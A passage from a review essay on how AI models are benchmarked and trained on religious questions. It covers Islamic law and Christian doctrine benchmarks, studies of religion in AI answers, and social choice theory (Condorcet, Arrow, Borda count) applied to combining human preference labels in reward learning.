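To check the model judge that marked the answers, two people in each language compared 48 answers with the reference rulings. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

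| Language | Between the two people | Between people and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Arabic | 0.69 | 0.68 |

These annotators were given the school of Islamic law and its ruling, so they only had to judge whether an answer matched the ruling, not decide what Islamic law requires. The Korean lawyers who agreed so well when they had a court's judgment in front of them had much the same task. The lower figure for Arabic may reflect the language, but different people marked the two sets, and 48 answers is a small sample.

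GPT-4o gave a fully correct answer to 46% of the English questions and 28% of the Arabic ones. In English it did best on Hanafi rulings (56%) and worst on Maliki ones (37%). Atif and colleagues suspect this is because more Hanafi material is available online. The reference answers may also have contributed. The researchers knew the Hanafi school best and corrected problems they noticed in several entries, so more errors may remain in the other schools' entries. Neither explanation is complete, because GPT-4o's Arabic scores for the four schools ranged only from 26% to 30%.

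The benchmark also tested whether models decline to answer when unsure. Atif and colleagues quote a proverb among jurists that whoever says "I don't know" has gathered half of knowledge. They told models to say this if they had the slightest doubt, but in English GPT-4o answered every question and got about 45% wrong. Training on lay raters' preferences could make this worse, because in the study by Hosking and colleagues, refusing a reasonable request lowered crowdworkers' ratings more than any factual error did.

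### Questions with four right answers

Some religious questions have no single right answer. In *IslamicMMLU*, Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) call right-or-wrong marking "fundamentally insufficient" for Islamic law, because a model has not made an error if it answers according to one school of law when the answer key is based on another. Their benchmark has 10,013 multiple-choice questions about the Quran, reports of the Prophet's words and deeds, and law. In 800 of the legal questions, all four options are valid, one for each school. These questions don't name a school, so a model's choices show which one it tends to follow.

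If a model had no preference, it would choose each school about 200 times. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the actual counts, $O_i$, depart from that:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{(O_i - 200)^2}{200}$$

The study's design is better than its reported results. Abdelaal and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time, or in about 285 of 800 answers. Even if the model split its other choices evenly, the test statistic would be about 48, far beyond what chance would produce. Yet they also report that, after a correction for testing 26 models, only Claude Opus 4.5 showed a significant preference, with a statistic of 16. The percentages and the tests can't both describe the same 800 answers, so it is unclear how strongly any of these models favours a school.

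An even split among the four schools may not serve users well either. Abdelaal and colleagues worry that a Maliki user may adopt Hanbali rulings from a model that favors the Hanbali school, but a model that picked schools at random would give the same user rulings from all four. A model would do better to ask which school the user follows or to name the school behind each ruling.

Developers could use the same 800 questions to test raters. If lay annotators from one country mostly chose Hanafi rulings, the developer would know before training that the reward model would learn to favor Hanafi law.

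Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to seven schools of Islamic law, four Sunni and three Shi'i, in *IslamicLegalBench*, which has 718 test items from 38 legal texts. They argue that a marker should judge whether an answer reasons well by a given school's method, since different methods can lead from the same source to different valid rulings. They also warn that datasets of rulings from a single source can create a "legal monoculture". A developer who hires one mufti to label every answer would run the same risk.

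Their results suggest which errors lay raters are likely to miss. The best of nine models was correct 68% of the time. Models did badly on moderately difficult tasks that depend on exact wording, such as listing the conditions of a contract. They did better on tasks that experts consider harder, where long, general reasoning made them look competent even when they lacked precise knowledge of the texts. A lay annotator can see that an answer reasons at length but is unlikely to notice that a condition is missing from a list. Six of the nine models also accepted the false assumption in more than 40% of the questions that contained one. A rater who shares the assumption will probably find such an answer more helpful than a correction.

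### Agreement when the disputes are left out

One way to avoid these difficulties is to ask only questions that have one answer. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) does this with IslamicFaithQA, a benchmark of 3,810 questions with short answers grounded in religious texts. It leaves questions with several valid answers to future work. For a question about when the time for the dawn prayer begins, the reference answer is "true dawn", and the judge marked a model wrong for equating dawn with sunrise.

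Even with the disputes removed, human annotators who checked 200 items reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.51. Their raw agreement may have been much higher. If each annotator marked a quarter of the answers correct and the rest incorrect, they would agree on 62.5% by chance, and a kappa of 0.51 would mean they agreed on about 82%. They would still have disagreed on nearly one answer in five, even with the reference answer in front of them. Some of those disagreements may resemble the dawn example, where an answer is nearly right in ordinary language but wrong in law.

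Bhatia and colleagues also trained models with a reward. A model judge scored each answer for accuracy, clarity, completeness and appropriateness, so the reward mixed doctrinal correctness with presentation. For a small Qwen model that had already learned from worked examples, this training raised the share of correct answers only from 30.6% to 30.8%. Giving the model access to the text of the Quran helped far more. Letting it look up verses raised the share to 38.9%, and letting it search repeatedly and read verses before answering raised it to 48.9%.

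### Four levels of Christian question

Christian traditions disagree about doctrine and about which doctrines matter most. Chao's benchmark, FMG-Bench, sorts its 120 scenarios into four levels, each requiring a different kind of answer. It also caps the score of an answer that fails badly, however well written it is.

| Level | Scenarios | Examples | A good answer | Highest score after a serious failure |
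|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary doctrine | 25 | The Trinity, the resurrection | States the shared creed clearly | 49 out of 100 |
| Secondary doctrine | 35 | Baptism, ordination, icons | Represents each tradition accurately | 74 |
| Tertiary doctrine | 25 | The end times, instruments in worship | Does not overstate certainty | 84 |
| Pastoral application | 35 | Abuse, grief, addiction | Puts safety and referral first | 49 |

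The levels matter for preference labels because raters may apply the same taste to all of them. A rater who likes to see several perspectives will judge an answer about baptism well, but that taste would mislead them on whether the Trinity is a core Christian belief, and it could do harm in an answer to a person in danger at home. Chao found a similar pattern in models. An instruction to compare perspectives raised their average score by 2.2 points on secondary doctrine but by only 0.3 on primary doctrine.

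Models sometimes treated a primary doctrine as one opinion among many, but this was uncommon, with 54 cases among 2,198 answers from models without special instructions. Chao suggests that models trained on human feedback learn to avoid giving offence, which makes them less likely to state a creed clearly. This is plausible, but the benchmark can't test it because it doesn't compare any model before and after such training.

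The first three levels come from a Protestant scheme called theological triage, which the Baptist theologian Albert Mohler popularised in 2004. To adapt the scheme to other traditions, Chao changes the marking criteria when a scenario concerns Catholic or Orthodox teaching, so that an answer loses points for presenting defined Catholic dogma as private opinion. Chao also points to similar rankings elsewhere, such as the "hierarchy of truths" that the Second Vatican Council recognised.

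The two adjustments don't fit together well. Chao matches defined dogma, the highest Catholic rank, to the primary level, but leaves apostolic succession and the sacramental character of ordination at the secondary level despite calling them defined dogma. An answer that misstates them can therefore still score 74, while one that denies a primary doctrine can score no more than 49. Catholic reviewers designing the benchmark from scratch would probably have set these limits differently.

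### Reviewers played by a model

Three AI models judged the answers in FMG-Bench, and Chao compared their scores with those of five reviewers that GPT-5.4 simulated from written descriptions: a Southern Baptist, a Roman Catholic, an Eastern Orthodox Christian, a Presbyterian and a member of the Assemblies of God. Chao discloses that the reviewers were simulated, calls the exercise preliminary, and planned to recruit three to five ministers, theologians or chaplains for a human review.

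The simulated reviewers scored 14 models' answers to 30 scenarios under four sets of instructions, which gives 1,680 comparisons. The judges gave a higher score than the reviewers in 92.3% of them, and their scores averaged nine points higher across all comparisons. The gap was widest on primary doctrine.

The gap between the judges' scores and the simulated reviewers' scores varied with the instructions, so it could change which answers score highest. If the 30 scenarios were typical, subtracting the gap from the judges' averages roughly estimates how the simulated reviewers would have scored the whole benchmark.

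| Instructions to the model | Judges' average | Average gap | Implied reviewers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 6.5 | 80.6 |
| General guidance on faith questions | 91.1 | 9.0 | 82.1 |
| Guidance and the user's tradition | 90.9 | 8.1 | 82.8 |
| Guidance, tradition and a request to compare views | 89.0 | 12.3 | 76.7 |

On this estimate, the benefit of general guidance shrinks from 4.0 points to 1.5. The request to compare views, which the judges scored above no instructions, becomes the worst of the four. Chao concludes more mildly that the benefit of guidance "may be somewhat inflated" and that the results probably understate the problem with comparison.

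It is unknown whether real clergy would agree with the simulated reviewers. The five reviewers agreed closely on theological and pastoral quality, with an alpha of 0.88. Chao reads this as agreement across traditions, but it is at least as likely to reflect the consistency of GPT-5.4, which simulated all five. GPT-5.4 also wrote some of the answers under review. A real Baptist pastor and Orthodox priest might agree far less, especially on secondary doctrine.

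### With and without "in Christianity"

The answer to a religious question can change when the question names a tradition. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network that wants AI models to represent every tradition well, publishes the *AI Christian Benchmark*. For the 2025 edition, the network had seven Christian scholars grade seven AI platforms on questions such as "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" The 2026 edition also lists a team of scholars. The French version, *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), describes results for 46 models on theology, ethics, emotional attachment and knowledge of the Bible.

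Some ethics questions came in two forms. One asked whether adultery is wrong if the user's spouse fully agrees to it, and the other asked whether it is wrong "in Christianity". Models averaged 3.9 out of 5 for ethics with the Christian framing and 2.3 without it.

The first form is an evaluative question and the second is a doctrinal one. A score of 2.3 on the first therefore measures how far a model's answers are from Christian ethics, and a secular philosopher might rate the same answers highly. Graham and Noble say they don't expect secular companies to give Christian answers unless the user asks for them, and that they are interested in the size of the gap.

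The second score comes closer to measuring accuracy, but it still depends on which version of Christianity the scorers had in mind. Churches disagree about remarriage after divorce, for example, and a model that reported the disagreement fairly could lose points with a scorer who thinks the Bible settles the matter. The 1.1 points that models lost even with the Christian frame may therefore reflect both errors and disputes among Christians.

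### What believers profess and what they think

The Gospel Coalition recommends that AI models answer questions about each tradition "from the consensus of its adherents". This is complicated because adherents often don't believe what their tradition teaches. The State of Theology, a survey of American adults by Ligonier Ministries and Lifeway Research, asks people whether they agree with short statements about God, sin and salvation. In 2022, about two-thirds of evangelicals agreed that everyone is born innocent in the eyes of God. This contradicts the doctrine of original sin, which the historic Protestant confessions share with the Catholic Church. The survey identified evangelicals by their beliefs about the Bible and salvation, so they were not evangelical in name only.

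Some evangelicals who say people are born innocent may mean only that a baby has done nothing wrong yet. But a lay annotator could read an AI answer the same way. If each of 15 evangelical raters independently has a 65% chance of preferring an answer that says people are born innocent, a majority will prefer it 89% of the time. The resulting label will then contradict what most of their churches officially teach.

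People can also know a doctrine without using it. In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (1996), the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil asked people what God is like, and most described a being who can be everywhere and attend to everything at once. The researchers then had participants listen to short stories and tested their recall. In one story, a boy trapped by rocks in a river prays while God is answering another prayer elsewhere, and God soon moves a rock to free him. Participants often misremembered such stories, recalling that God had finished one task before turning to the next, as a person would.

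The wording of the stories may have encouraged this reading. Still, the experiment suggests that the belief someone states when asked directly can differ from the one they use to follow a story. A rater comparing two AI answers about prayer reads quickly and may rely on the everyday picture of God. They could prefer an answer in which God "gets round to" a request, then reject that idea in a questionnaire.

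A believer's preference is weak evidence of doctrine, though it is good evidence of what that believer finds convincing or comforting. The instructions given to raters may matter a great deal. An evangelical who thinks that people are born innocent may still know that their church teaches original sin, and would then choose correctly if asked which answer states the church's teaching. Researchers could test this by showing the same AI answers to lay members and clergy of one denomination, and asking both groups which answer they agree with and which one reports the teaching accurately. If the groups differed only on the first question, lay raters could still judge doctrinal accuracy under the right instructions.

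### How often people expect religion in an answer

Believers may also want answers to mention religion. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, studied this with the AllFaith benchmark, built by a consortium of four religiously affiliated American universities. They surveyed 1,125 American adults, who each rated ten questions about matters such as grief, forgiveness and honesty, giving about 33 ratings for each of the 343 questions. Participants said whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes").

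According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), Americans expected religion in answers 45–59% of the time, depending on the topic, while AI models mentioned it only 5–16% of the time. These figures cover only the 150 questions, out of the 343, that Wingate and colleagues kept because they had the largest mismatch between people's expectations and models' behaviour, so the benchmark was bound to show a large gap.

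Chance adds to the effect. Suppose people really expected religion in half of the answers to each of the 343 questions, and models mentioned it equally rarely across them. With 33 ratings per question, some questions would score above 50% by luck, and the 150 highest would average about 58%.

The questions were also selected. Most came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers told an AI model to discard a question unless a good answer would probably have to draw on religion or spirituality. The consortium's members added questions on subjects where they thought religion offers valuable insight. The survey therefore can't show how often people expect religion in answers to everyday moral questions in general.

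The selection may also explain an inconsistency in the paper. Wingate and colleagues conclude that models bring up religion more readily when answering abstract questions about death and meaning than practical ones about grief and marriage. But on the final 150 questions, models mentioned religion most often in answers about grief and less often in those about meaning and purpose. If models had mentioned religion in their answers to many of the abstract questions, those questions would have shown little mismatch and been dropped.

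Across all 343 questions, people's expectations and models' mentions of religion correlated at only 0.26, so models were not bringing up religion mainly where people expected it. Noise may partly explain the weak correlation, since most questions had similar average ratings and 33 people are too few to distinguish them precisely.

The ratings are weak evidence of which answers people would prefer. The survey asked about a conversation "between two ordinary people", and participants never saw an AI answer. The average rating was close to 3, which means "maybe". People can also expect religion in an answer without wanting it. For the question "How old is the universe?", about 65% of ratings counted as expecting religion in the answer. GPT-5.4 replied that it is about 13.8 billion years old and did not mention religion, and many of the same people might have been content with that.

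The benchmark also does not assess doctrine. An answer that names a faith, a practice such as prayer or a figure such as a rabbi gets full marks, however inaccurate it is. Deciding whether an answer mentions religion still takes judgment. For example, Wingate and colleagues present GPT-5.4's advice to someone who regrets past mistakes as having no religious content, although it suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor".

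More religious participants expected more religion in answers, so the makeup of a group of raters would affect how much religion they look for. The researchers suggest that a model could offer religious help as one option or ask whether the user would like it, rather than include religion in every answer. Axios also describes a companion study by the same consortium, in which models asked about conversion tended to steer users towards Catholicism, the Baha'i faith and Sikhism and away from Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Mentioning religion more often would not by itself correct this kind of bias.

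### Consultations with religious leaders

AI companies have begun to consult religious specialists directly. ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes several examples. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, but it did not list the traditions. That month, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the Vatican's presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. Representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have also met with the Vatican, and Microsoft has been active in religious outreach.

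Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher of religion at the University of Notre Dame, attended one of Anthropic's meetings with Christians from several denominations. The company first explained its models in plain terms. The guests then gave feedback and discussed questions ranging from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. Sullivan was impressed by how seriously the company engaged with religion.

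A discussion of this kind can show a developer which questions a tradition considers important and where a model's answers would offend or mislead. Unlike labelling, it does not produce a ruling for each school or a check on thousands of answers. The report does not describe how the guests' comments affected training. In May 2026, Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in either OpenAI's Model Spec or Claude's constitution. Paul Martens of Baylor University, one of the AllFaith researchers, told Deseret News (2026) that the group wants "a real conversation" with AI companies about how their models treat people of faith.

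It is also unclear what the companies would do when their guests disagree. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should "reflect that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Rulings on the funeral prayer can't be averaged, because two schools prescribe it and two do not. Weighting the schools by their number of followers would give every user the ruling of the larger side.

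Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, has a more basic objection. He thinks companies that look for moral principles in religion treat it as a rule book, which suits scriptural religions such as Judaism, Christianity and Islam better than faiths that are not mainly systems of ethics. He says scholars have long argued that religion can't be separated from the "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways people live it. If he is right, a lay believer who departs from official doctrine is not always mistaken about their religion. FiqhQA was possible because Islamic jurists wrote down their rulings and a Kuwaiti encyclopedia collected them. A tradition based mainly on ritual and custom may have no such book to check an answer against, and its practitioners may be the best authority a developer can find.

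## What theory says about combining judgments

Even if practitioners are the best authority on a tradition, a developer still has to combine their judgments into one label or score, as with lay annotators or specialists who disagree. Mathematicians, economists and legal scholars have studied how to combine judgments since the eighteenth century, mostly for elections and courts. Their results rest on assumptions that fit some questions about doctrine, law and ethics much better than others.

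### When a majority beats its members

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the result now called the jury theorem. It concerns a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. Each of an odd number of voters, $n$, picks the correct answer with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

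As the group grows, this probability rises towards 1 if $p$ is above one half and falls towards 0 if $p$ is below one half.

| Each rater is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 75% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 25% | 2% |

Labelling projects rarely meet the condition of independence, because raters share misconceptions. Suppose 60% of the pairs in a dataset are straightforward, and each rater gets those right 80% of the time. The other 40% involve a common misconception, such as that every church treats baptism as a symbol, and each rater gets those right only 30% of the time. The average rater is then right 60% of the time. A majority of 11 raters will be right on 99% of the straightforward pairs but only 8% of the others, or 62% overall. Adding more raters lowers that figure towards 60%, because the majority of a very large group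 gets all the straightforward pairs right and all the others wrong.

In a 2016 working paper on jury theorems, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. The example shows one form of this tension. Over the whole dataset, the raters are competent, but their mistakes are correlated. Within each kind of pair, they judge independently, but they are not competent on the second kind. Dietrich and Spiekermann also reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, because they think it rests on unjustified premises.

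The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this its main metaphysical assumption in *Jury Theorems*. Doctrinal questions usually have a correct answer once the tradition is named, but evaluative questions may not. Suppose 60% of the available raters are Baptists and 40% are Catholics, and each answers according to their own belief about whether an infant baptism is valid. The majority of a random panel of 11 will choose the Baptist answer 75% of the time, and for a panel of 101 this rises to 98%. The arithmetic is the same as before, but these percentages measure only how reliably the label matches the larger group's belief.

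### A majority that contradicts itself

When some judgments depend on others, the majority's judgments can be inconsistent even if each rater's are consistent. The American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this in courts with several judges, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox.

Suppose an answer about the funeral prayer is acceptable only if it states a school's ruling correctly and the user follows that school. The user has not named a school but has given some hints. Three raters judge the answer.

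| | States the ruling correctly | Fits the user's tradition | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A developer who asks these three people only for an overall verdict will reject the answer, but one who takes their majority vote on each criterion of a rubric will accept it. Longer rubrics make this conflict more likely. If a rubric has seven criteria, 90% of raters think an answer meets any given one, and their doubts about different criteria are unrelated, only 48% will think it meets all seven.

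The better procedure depends on which mistake matters more. Suppose that 11 raters judge each of the two criteria correctly 60% of the time, and that all their judgments are independent. The table shows how often each procedure would accept the answer.

| The answer in fact | Voting on each criterion | Voting on the overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both criteria | 57% | 17% |
| States the ruling correctly but is for the wrong school | 19% | 3% |

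Voting on the overall verdict rarely lets a bad answer through, but it rejects most good ones.

Majority voting is not the only method with this problem. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that, for propositions linked in this way, no procedure can do all of the following:

- accept any consistent set of judgments from each rater
- treat all raters alike
- settle every proposition by the same rule, using only the judgments on that proposition
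- always reach a complete and consistent set of collective judgments.

A rubric avoids the contradiction by giving up the third condition, since raters judge the criteria and a formula calculates the verdict. A dataset of clicks contains no judgments on the criteria, so it doesn't reveal the contradiction. A developer who trains on both rubric scores and overall preferences still faces it, and the two signals can pull the model in opposite directions.

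### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Preferences can clash in a similar way even without criteria. Suppose three raters rank three answers about the boyfriend's baptism: one is accurate but blunt, one is kind but vague, and one refers the user to a priest or minister.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Accurate | Kind | Referral |
| Rater 2 | Kind | Referral | Accurate |
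| Rater 3 | Referral | Accurate | Kind |

Two of the three annotators prefer the accurate answer to the kind answer, two prefer the kind answer to the referral, and two prefer the referral to the accurate answer. So whichever answer the developer picks, a majority would prefer a different one.

No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same numbers to show why. In the Bradley–Terry model, a two-to-one preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but the differences between three scores taken in a circle always add up to zero. The model's best fit gives all three answers the same score, as if nobody had a preference.

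Dong and colleagues also found that the problem can get worse when a reward model distinguishes more finely between answers. A model that cannot tell two answers apart has to give them the same score, which loses information but also hides any cycle that runs through them. Finer distinctions preserve more information but expose more cycles. In experiments with ratings of jokes and sushi, among other data, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Training a reward model to separate Catholic from Baptist answers could therefore expose conflicts that a cruder model would hide.

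If many raters rank three answers at random, a cycle appears about 9% of the time. With enough answers, cycles become almost certain. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves this for its own model of random preferences. Real raters share tastes and training, so their rankings probably produce fewer cycles.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting three conditions. First, if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree. Second, the collective order of any two options must depend only on how people order those two. Third, no one person's ranking may always decide the result.

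*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem and a related theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to training on human feedback. Sen showed that a rule that handles all preferences and respects unanimous ones cannot also guarantee two people the final say, each on a matter of their own. This is a problem for letting Catholics decide how a model describes Catholic teaching and Baptists how it describes Baptist teaching. But the conflict arises only when each group would overrule the other on the other's teaching, so the idea may still work among groups willing to leave each other alone.

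### What Bradley–Terry does with divided raters

A reward model always produces a ranking, and no single rater dictates it, so the model has to break one of Arrow's other conditions. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that it follows a voting rule called Borda count, which scores an option by its average chance of beating a rival. They proved that, with unlimited labels and a free choice of score for each answer, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers in exactly this order.

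The reason lies in how the training ends. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the model fits best when the wins that its scores predict for each answer match the wins that the answer actually had:

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

An answer with more wins in total must then have a higher score, whichever rivals it beat.

Suppose a user asks whether their boyfriend's infant baptism was real. Answer A is yes, Answer B is a noncommittal summary of what different churches think, and Answer C is no. Of the raters, 55% rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A.

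| | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (it was real) | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0 |
| B (survey of views) | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| C (it was not real) | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 | −0.99 |

Answer A wins every majority vote, yet B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 63% of raters prefer B to A, although only 45% do. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example, in which three out of five people like blue best but the rule picks red.

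Training can then turn a modest gap into a large one. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{t\,r(y)}$, where $t$ is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker. With $t$ at 5, a model that was equally likely to give A or B would end up giving B about 14 times as often as A.

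Answer A would outscore B if raters compared only those two, but B leads when C is included, even though hardly anyone would mind losing C. The model therefore violates Arrow's condition that the order of two options should depend on those two alone. The result also depends on how often each answer appears. If the developer draws both answers in each pair at random from a pool, B outscores A once answers like C make up more than 10% of the pool.

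Halpern and colleagues point out that AI models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the mix of answers in the pool reflects how the developer sampled as well as what people want. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to define closeness. Two answers about the funeral prayer may differ only by the word "not" and so be near-copies by most measures of wording, even though they give opposite legal rulings.

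### Is the survey a bad result?

Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours broad acceptability over strong support, and they repeat the classic criticism that it rewards bland options. For the baptism question, the bland option, a survey of views, may well be best. Under Chao's benchmark, answers on secondary doctrine should compare views fairly, and nobody ranks the survey last. But Borda count would also favour a survey when a Catholic asks what the Catholic Church teaches, where it would be a poor answer.

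The developer cannot tell from the clicks which case applies, because clicks don't record how much people care. Suppose raters value each answer from 0 to 1 and always click on the one they value more. The two populations below would then produce identical labels.

| | A's supporters value A, B, C at | The others value A, B, C at | Average value of A | Average value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
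| Population 2 | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.51 |

B is a much better choice for the first population, and A is for the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the order of average values. They also found that the Bradley–Terry model does recover it if raters' departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. That is plausible when the departures are slips of attention, but much less plausible on contested questions, where an answer that gives a firm verdict divides people more than one that surveys the different views.

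Pooling causes similar trouble when raters use different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful reply 4% of the time, one trained only on helpfulness labels 52%, and one trained on both 25%. If some raters judge doctrine and others judge warmth, a pooled reward model could similarly fall between the two standards, and nothing in the data would show that they had been mixed.

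Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. If A's supporters falsely ranked B last, B's total would fall from 1.45 to 0.90 and A would come first. Paid annotators have little to gain from this, but church members who volunteer to rate answers about their own faith might have more. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give nobody a reason to misreport. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one rater at random and follows that person's preferences.

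Processing the labels differently changes the rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, so A would come first. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, defend standard training on related grounds. They show that it does respect majorities under certain assumptions. Dong and colleagues report that one of these assumptions is that a single person labels each pair. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one label. But the majority's choice on such a pair is just that one rater's choice, so the result guarantees that training respects the collected labels, not the majority view of the wider group of possible raters.

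### When everyone agrees and the score does not

The results on Borda count assume that the reward model can give each answer any score. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and each rater's ranking also comes from a weighted sum. They tested two axioms. Pareto optimality requires one answer to score higher than another if every rater prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it.

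Ge and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training can violate both, as can any training that minimises a penalty of the same general shape, which includes most of the usual choices. The failure of Pareto optimality is more surprising, because every standard voting rule satisfies it in ordinary elections.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a case that needs only one rater. In the version below, which uses invented features and numbers, the rater cares ten times as much about accuracy as about warmth, and the reward model has a limited total weight to divide between the two.

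| | Warmth | Accuracy | Rater's own score (0.1 × warmth + accuracy) | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Answer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer 3 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | −0.01 |

The rater prefers Answer 1 to Answer 3 and Answer 3 to Answer 2. In two of the three comparisons, the answers differ greatly in warmth and hardly at all in accuracy. The model reduces its penalty most by putting nearly all its weight on warmth, so it ranks Answer 2 above Answer 3, the reverse of the rater's preference. With several raters, nobody has to impose the limit on the weights. Large score gaps increase the penalty on pairs the raters disagree about, so their disagreement limits the weights.

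A reward model could therefore get small but important points of doctrine wrong, even where every rater got them right, if the large differences in a dataset are mostly differences of tone. The theorem shows only that some sets of answers produce this failure, not that it is common. Many developers also train the features together with the weights, which the linear model leaves out. But Hollender and Kraiczy proved that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible scoring, such as when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with limits on its parameters.

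Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that large groups of raters are rarely unanimous. They therefore treat written principles as the voters, so a violation means that every principle favours one answer and the reward model scores the other higher. Such failures could partly explain why Buyl and colleagues' reward models sometimes ranked answers contrary to a consensus of principles.

These failures can be addressed by changing either the training method or the data. Ge and colleagues designed a different rule, based on Copeland's, that satisfies both axioms, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm with fewer violations than Bradley–Terry on synthetic and real data. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training and change the data. If the comparisons evenly cover every direction in which answers can differ, and the differences are equally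 large, a linear reward model satisfies Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions, though it can still go against a consistent majority. A developer could move towards such data by adding pairs of answers that match in tone and differ only in doctrine.

### How much value the clicks can lose

Axioms classify a method as passing or failing. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, instead measure how bad the result can be. They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers by a personal Bradley–Terry formula. A number $\beta$ sets how sharply choices respond to value. The distortion of a method is the worst case, over all possible populations, of the ratio

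$$\frac{\text{average value of the best available policy}}{\text{average value of the policy that the method produces}}$$

where a policy is a model's way of choosing answers. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users could get as little as a third of the value available.

If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

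$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

Standard training without the penalty for drifting from the starting model does worse than this in some cases, but never worse than $D(\beta)^2$.

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing the better answer when it is worth 0.2 more | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
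| 5 | 73% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 88% | 5.0 | 25.0 |

The proof of the lower limit relies on a minority with strong needs. Suppose $\beta$ is 5 and 20% of users follow the Maliki school. They value the Maliki ruling at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 80% value the Maliki ruling at 0 and each of many general answers at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses the Maliki ruling, and the majority chooses against it only slightly more often than for it, so every pair of answers splits almost evenly. The Maliki ruling has an average value of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the labels are so close to random that no method can identify it as the best answer.

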